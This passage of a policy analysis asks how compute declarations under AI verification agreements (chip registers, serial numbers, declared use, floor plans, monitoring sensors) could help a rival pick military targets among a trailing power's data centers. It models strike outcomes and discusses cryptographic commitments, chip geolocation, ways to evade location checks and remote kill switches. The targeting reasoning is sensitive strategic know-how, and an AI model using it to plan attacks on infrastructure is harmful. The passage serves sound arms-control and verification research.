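The owner can also hide what each building is used for. Epoch AI acknowledges on its website, which 404 Media quotes, that analysts can study a site thoroughly without learning which companies use it. A developer can rent chips in several places and move its work between them, so even a rival with a complete map of China's data centers might not know which ones were training a particular model. This protection is weakest for the largest projects, because few sites can run them. A rival trying to stop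 the biggest training run in China would probably start with Horinger and the two other sites of about the same size.

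## What a declaration of sites and chips would tell an attacker

A rival with good satellites will probably find a country's largest AI data centers and miss many of the small ones. It could learn where those are from a compute declaration, in which a state tells another state or an inspectorate what AI chips it has and where they are. Researchers have proposed such declarations so that governments could check each other's compliance with future limits on AI. In their proposals, they write much more about protecting models and code from theft than about protecting buildings from attack.

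### What states would have to reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four coauthors, describes a system for organizations that have thousands of advanced AI chips. Each organization would declare the clusters it owns, possibly down to a register of individual chips, and what those clusters did, including the models they trained and the data and code they used. Inspectors would check that the declared work happened and followed the rules, and would look for undeclared work and undeclared clusters.

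Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking, which they call layers because each could in principle be enough if the others failed. Security features built into chips could sign a record of what the chips ran. Devices on the cables could sample the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure how much power the chips draw. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could begin using these layers fairly soon, but cheaters could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

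Scher and Thiergart begin with a simpler system. Countries would report which data centers house AI chips and keep a register of the chips' owners and locations. Inspectors would count the chips, check for a random sample of the expected serial numbers, and install cameras to make sure nobody moved any chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving the chips into a few buildings to make this easier.

Other proposals have similar requirements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and four include kill switches, which would let someone disable the chips.

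Baker and colleagues say in a footnote that an adversary could hypothetically use ownership declarations to choose military targets, but that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. They also say states could reduce the risk through deterrence and shielding. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because START I let mobile launchers leave their declared bases in a crisis.

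The same paper also includes cyberattacks and physical attacks among the possible penalties for a serious violation, although Baker and colleagues hope the threat would make them unnecessary. They note that knowing where clusters are could help with enforcement. A trailing power would therefore have to expect that its rivals might use the list to choose targets, even if nobody leaked it.

Scher and Thiergart are more concerned about inspectors seeing code. In some of the futures they consider, a government might consider its model weights and designs as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. It could then reveal the addresses of its data centers and still keep the weights and designs secret, but it would have less protection for the chips it needs to use them.

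### What each item adds to satellite images

Declaring the coordinates of a very large site would tell an attacker little. Outside researchers have already found Huawei's buildings at Horinger, and Iran published a map of Stargate UAE before it opened. But if a site has 5,000 chips in an ordinary industrial building, the address may be the main thing an attacker lacks. Researchers have matched only a small share of the world's AI chips to particular buildings. Intelligence agencies have probably done better, but a complete list would still reveal a great deal.

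Chip counts would also be most useful to an attacker for small sites, because it could use them to decide which of those sites were worth a missile. An attacker does not need an exact count to see that a large site such as Horinger matters.

Serial numbers help inspectors notice a missing or substituted chip, but an attacker could use them to identify chips that the owner would struggle to replace, such as Nvidia A100s, which are hard for Russia to buy because of sanctions. If a country had smuggled in some of its chips, the numbers might also expose the sellers.

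A register that owners had to update after every move would be even more dangerous. It would have required Yandex to declare the new sites to which it moved its supercomputers after the October strikes. A treaty could let a state suspend updates in an emergency, as START I did. That would protect equipment the state could move, but not the buildings it had already declared.

Satellite images rarely show what a building's chips are doing, so a declaration of use could tell an attacker which of many similar sites is training the most advanced model. Baker and colleagues want to keep such declarations confidential. Inspectors could run their tests on a secure computer that reported only whether the model had passed. An attacker might still learn something by seeing inspectors run the tests for advanced models at only one site.

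Design information helps an attacker who already has the address. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks at data centers. A data center's plans could show which hall would house the training cluster. With floor plans of Yandex's data centers, Ukraine might have hit the supercomputers that the company says survived.

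The plans might also show how the site gets its power and water. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes both among the resources an adversary could attack to hold back a country's AI. An attacker can see power lines from above, but not how long the backup generators could run or whether a second line could carry the full load. If it couldn't, destroying one substation might stop the whole site.

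Monitoring equipment would let an attacker follow activity inside the building. Power readings could show that a large training run had been going for two months, and cameras could show after a strike whether the chips were still there. Baker and colleagues propose cameras that inspectors check on site, as IAEA inspectors do. Such cameras would not need relay stations like those American technicians reportedly bugged in Iraq.

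Baker and colleagues warn that the sensors could also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They recommend that both sides examine the designs, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The owner could also keep the devices off the internet, so that an inspector could not easily send a command to many of them at once. Human inspectors would have escorts, as in nuclear arms control.

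### A trailing power with 45 sites

Suppose a trailing power has 500,000 H100-equivalents, with 60,000 at each of five large sites and 5,000 at each of 40 small ones. The small sites each use about 5 megawatts, less than Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. A rival has found all five large sites and ten of the small ones, which together have 350,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates from chip sales that the country has between 400,000 and 700,000 in total.

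The table compares what the rival would know after three forms of declaration. The last column assumes that the rival attacks every site it knows about and has a 90% chance of disabling each one.

| What the trailing power declares | Sites the rival can locate | What the rival knows about the rest | H100-equivalents left after an attack, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | Between 50,000 and 350,000 H100-equivalents at an unknown number of sites | 185,000 |
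| A national total | 15 | Exactly 150,000, at an unknown number of sites | 185,000 |
| The total, with the number and size of sites | 15 | 30 more sites with 5,000 each | 185,000 |
| A full list with addresses | 45 | Nothing left to find | 50,000 |

A full list of sites would greatly increase the damage from an attack. A training run that takes three months on all the chips would take about eight months on the 185,000 H100-equivalents left after an attack without the list, and 30 months on the 50,000 left after an attack with it, assuming the remaining sites could work together. The extra damage is all at the 30 small sites the rival had not found. A country with all its chips at five large sites would have lost almost nothing by publishing their addresses.

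A national total changes what the rival expects an attack to achieve, though it does not help the rival hit anything. A rival that believed the low estimate of 400,000 would have expected about 85,000 to survive an attack. Learning that 185,000 would survive makes attacking look less worthwhile. A rival that believed the high estimate of 700,000 would have expected 385,000 to survive, so the true total makes an attack look more worthwhile. A trailing power therefore has more to lose from declaring an honest total if its rival has been overestimating it, as foreign analysts overestimated China's missile force in the 1970s.

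The rival can also use the declared total to tell when its search is over. Suppose it spends two more years looking and finds the last 30 sites. It would know from the declaration that it had found everything, whereas otherwise it would still have to allow for another 200,000 H100-equivalents somewhere.

Declaring the number and size of the sites makes the search easier, because the rival can ignore large sites and concentrate on buildings that use about 5 megawatts. If the country has 2,000 such buildings, including the 30 data centers, a rival that bombed them at random would hit about 66 wrong buildings for every right one. If the declaration also named the provinces containing the 30 data centers, and those provinces had only 400 such buildings, the rival would hit about 12 wrong buildings for every right one.

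A rival that wanted to stop one project might learn more from a declaration of use than from any of these. Suppose the project uses one large site and eight small ones. The rival could attack nine sites instead of 45, and its leaders might find that much easier to approve. But the trailing power could move the work to its other 400,000 H100-equivalents, so the attack might not delay the project for long.

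Moving all the chips into a few buildings, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would expose the country even if nobody misused the data. If the trailing power put 100,000 H100-equivalents at each of its five large sites, and each attack had a 90% chance of success, the rival would have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of disabling all five. With 45 known sites, the chance of disabling them all would be less than 1% (0.9^45). Koopmanschap and Barten see an advantage in centralization because an operator could cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point, but an attacker would value that point for the same reason.

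### Ways to limit what an attacker learns

A state could declare a national total and keep its addresses secret. Other governments could check the number of new chips at the factories because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. If a trailing power imports its chips, the seller's government may already know most of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten report an estimate that attributes 1.12 million leading AI chips to China, although researchers have not traced those to particular companies. Older chips would be harder to count because nobody kept a central register of their sales. A total would also not show how the chips were being used.

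Cryptography would let a state commit itself to a full list without revealing it. For each site, the state would write down the address, the number of chips and a long random number. It would use a standard mathematical function to turn each entry into a short code, and hand over only the codes. Nobody could practically work backward from a code to an address, and the random number would stop a rival from trying the address of every suspicious building until one matched. When the state later revealed an entry, inspectors would recalculate the code to confirm that the entry had not changed, and then visit the site.

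If five of the 45 entries were false and inspectors opened five at random, they would have a 46% chance of picking at least one false entry. The list would also help if a rival found a suspicious data center in some other way. The state would have to open the matching entry or admit that there wasn't one, but it could keep the others closed.

But each opened entry would stay useful to an attacker for years. At five entries a year, inspectors would know all 45 sites after nine years. The state could slow this by letting them return to sites they had already seen, but they would then be less likely to find false entries.

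Another option is to give the list to an international inspectorate that would tell governments only whether a state was complying. Baker and colleagues leave open which organization should do the checking. A trailing power would want inspectors employed by the organization itself rather than lent by governments, as most of UNSCOM's staff in Iraq were. It might also share Iran's worry that an inspectorate could lawfully pass information to a board that includes its enemies.

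Even an honest inspectorate would hold all the addresses in one place. The IAEA says Iran obtained some of the agency's confidential documents, and a similar theft could expose 30 small sites that satellites might have taken years to find. If the inspectorate held only codes instead of addresses, a thief could learn only about the sites the state had already opened.

Inspectors could also do without some of the information an attacker would most want. They could count the chips in a hall without seeing the generators, or analyze power readings on site and report the results months later. But a delayed report is of little use if a forbidden training run finishes first, and inspectors who cannot see the whole building may miss a hidden room. Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff between detecting cheating and helping an attacker would apply to each limit.

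A state can avoid giving up its list and getting nothing back if the two sides exchange information in stages, and simultaneously at each stage. They could start with totals, then exchange the addresses of large sites that satellites had already found, and leave the small sites until the earlier steps had worked. The exchange would still be unequal. If the leader had 400 sites and the trailing power had 45, the leader could attack every site on the list it received, while the trailing power might not have enough missiles to spare for all 400.

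### Chip location checks and the Nvidia dispute

A chip could also reveal its location without a written declaration. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be at most about 200 kilometers away. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

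A circle with a radius of 200 kilometers covers about 125,000 square kilometers, the size of the largest deployment area under START I. Locating a chip to within such a circle is enough to show that it has stayed in a permitted country, and using several servers could narrow the area. The circle is too large to aim a missile at, but a rival would have years to search it.

Location checks also have gaps. A chip that is not connected to the internet cannot respond, and someone who extracted its secret key could make another device respond in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined government, and they expect more resistant chips to take at least two years to develop.

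Remote shutdown would be a greater danger than location tracking. A rival that could shut the chips down remotely might disable all 45 of the trailing power's sites at once without knowing where any of them were. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could abuse chips designed to refuse forbidden work, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

In 2025, China publicly objected to AI chips that can be tracked and shut down remotely. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location verification for AI chips subject to American export restrictions, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip intended for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chip-tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature, according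 to TRT World.

In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors" for remote access or control. A few days later, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that its chips should never have them.

The dispute is good evidence that Beijing does not want a foreign company to be able to find or disable chips in China, but weaker evidence that it fears air strikes on its data centers. The regulator said it was protecting users' networks and data, and it may also have wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Under the system it objected to, Americans would have learned where the chips were without telling China anything in return, so Beijing might respond differently to a mutual declaration.

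The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips are still where they are supposed to be, using site inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. In March 2026, the main American chip industry group called these requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

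The bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defense act. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, expected the final text in December. She quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would let the Commerce Department choose which kind of check to require and give the department up to a year to impose it. She objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrived.

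If the department chose location signals, companies or officials in the United States could build a partial map of other countries' AI chips without any compute declaration. The map would omit chips from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. It would be most complete for countries that buy nearly all their chips from American companies.

The United States and China have not agreed to declare their compute to each other. Before their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal under discussion was for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

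After the meeting, the White House said the two countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. A government could use the channel to report an accident caused by an AI system without revealing the number or location of its chips.
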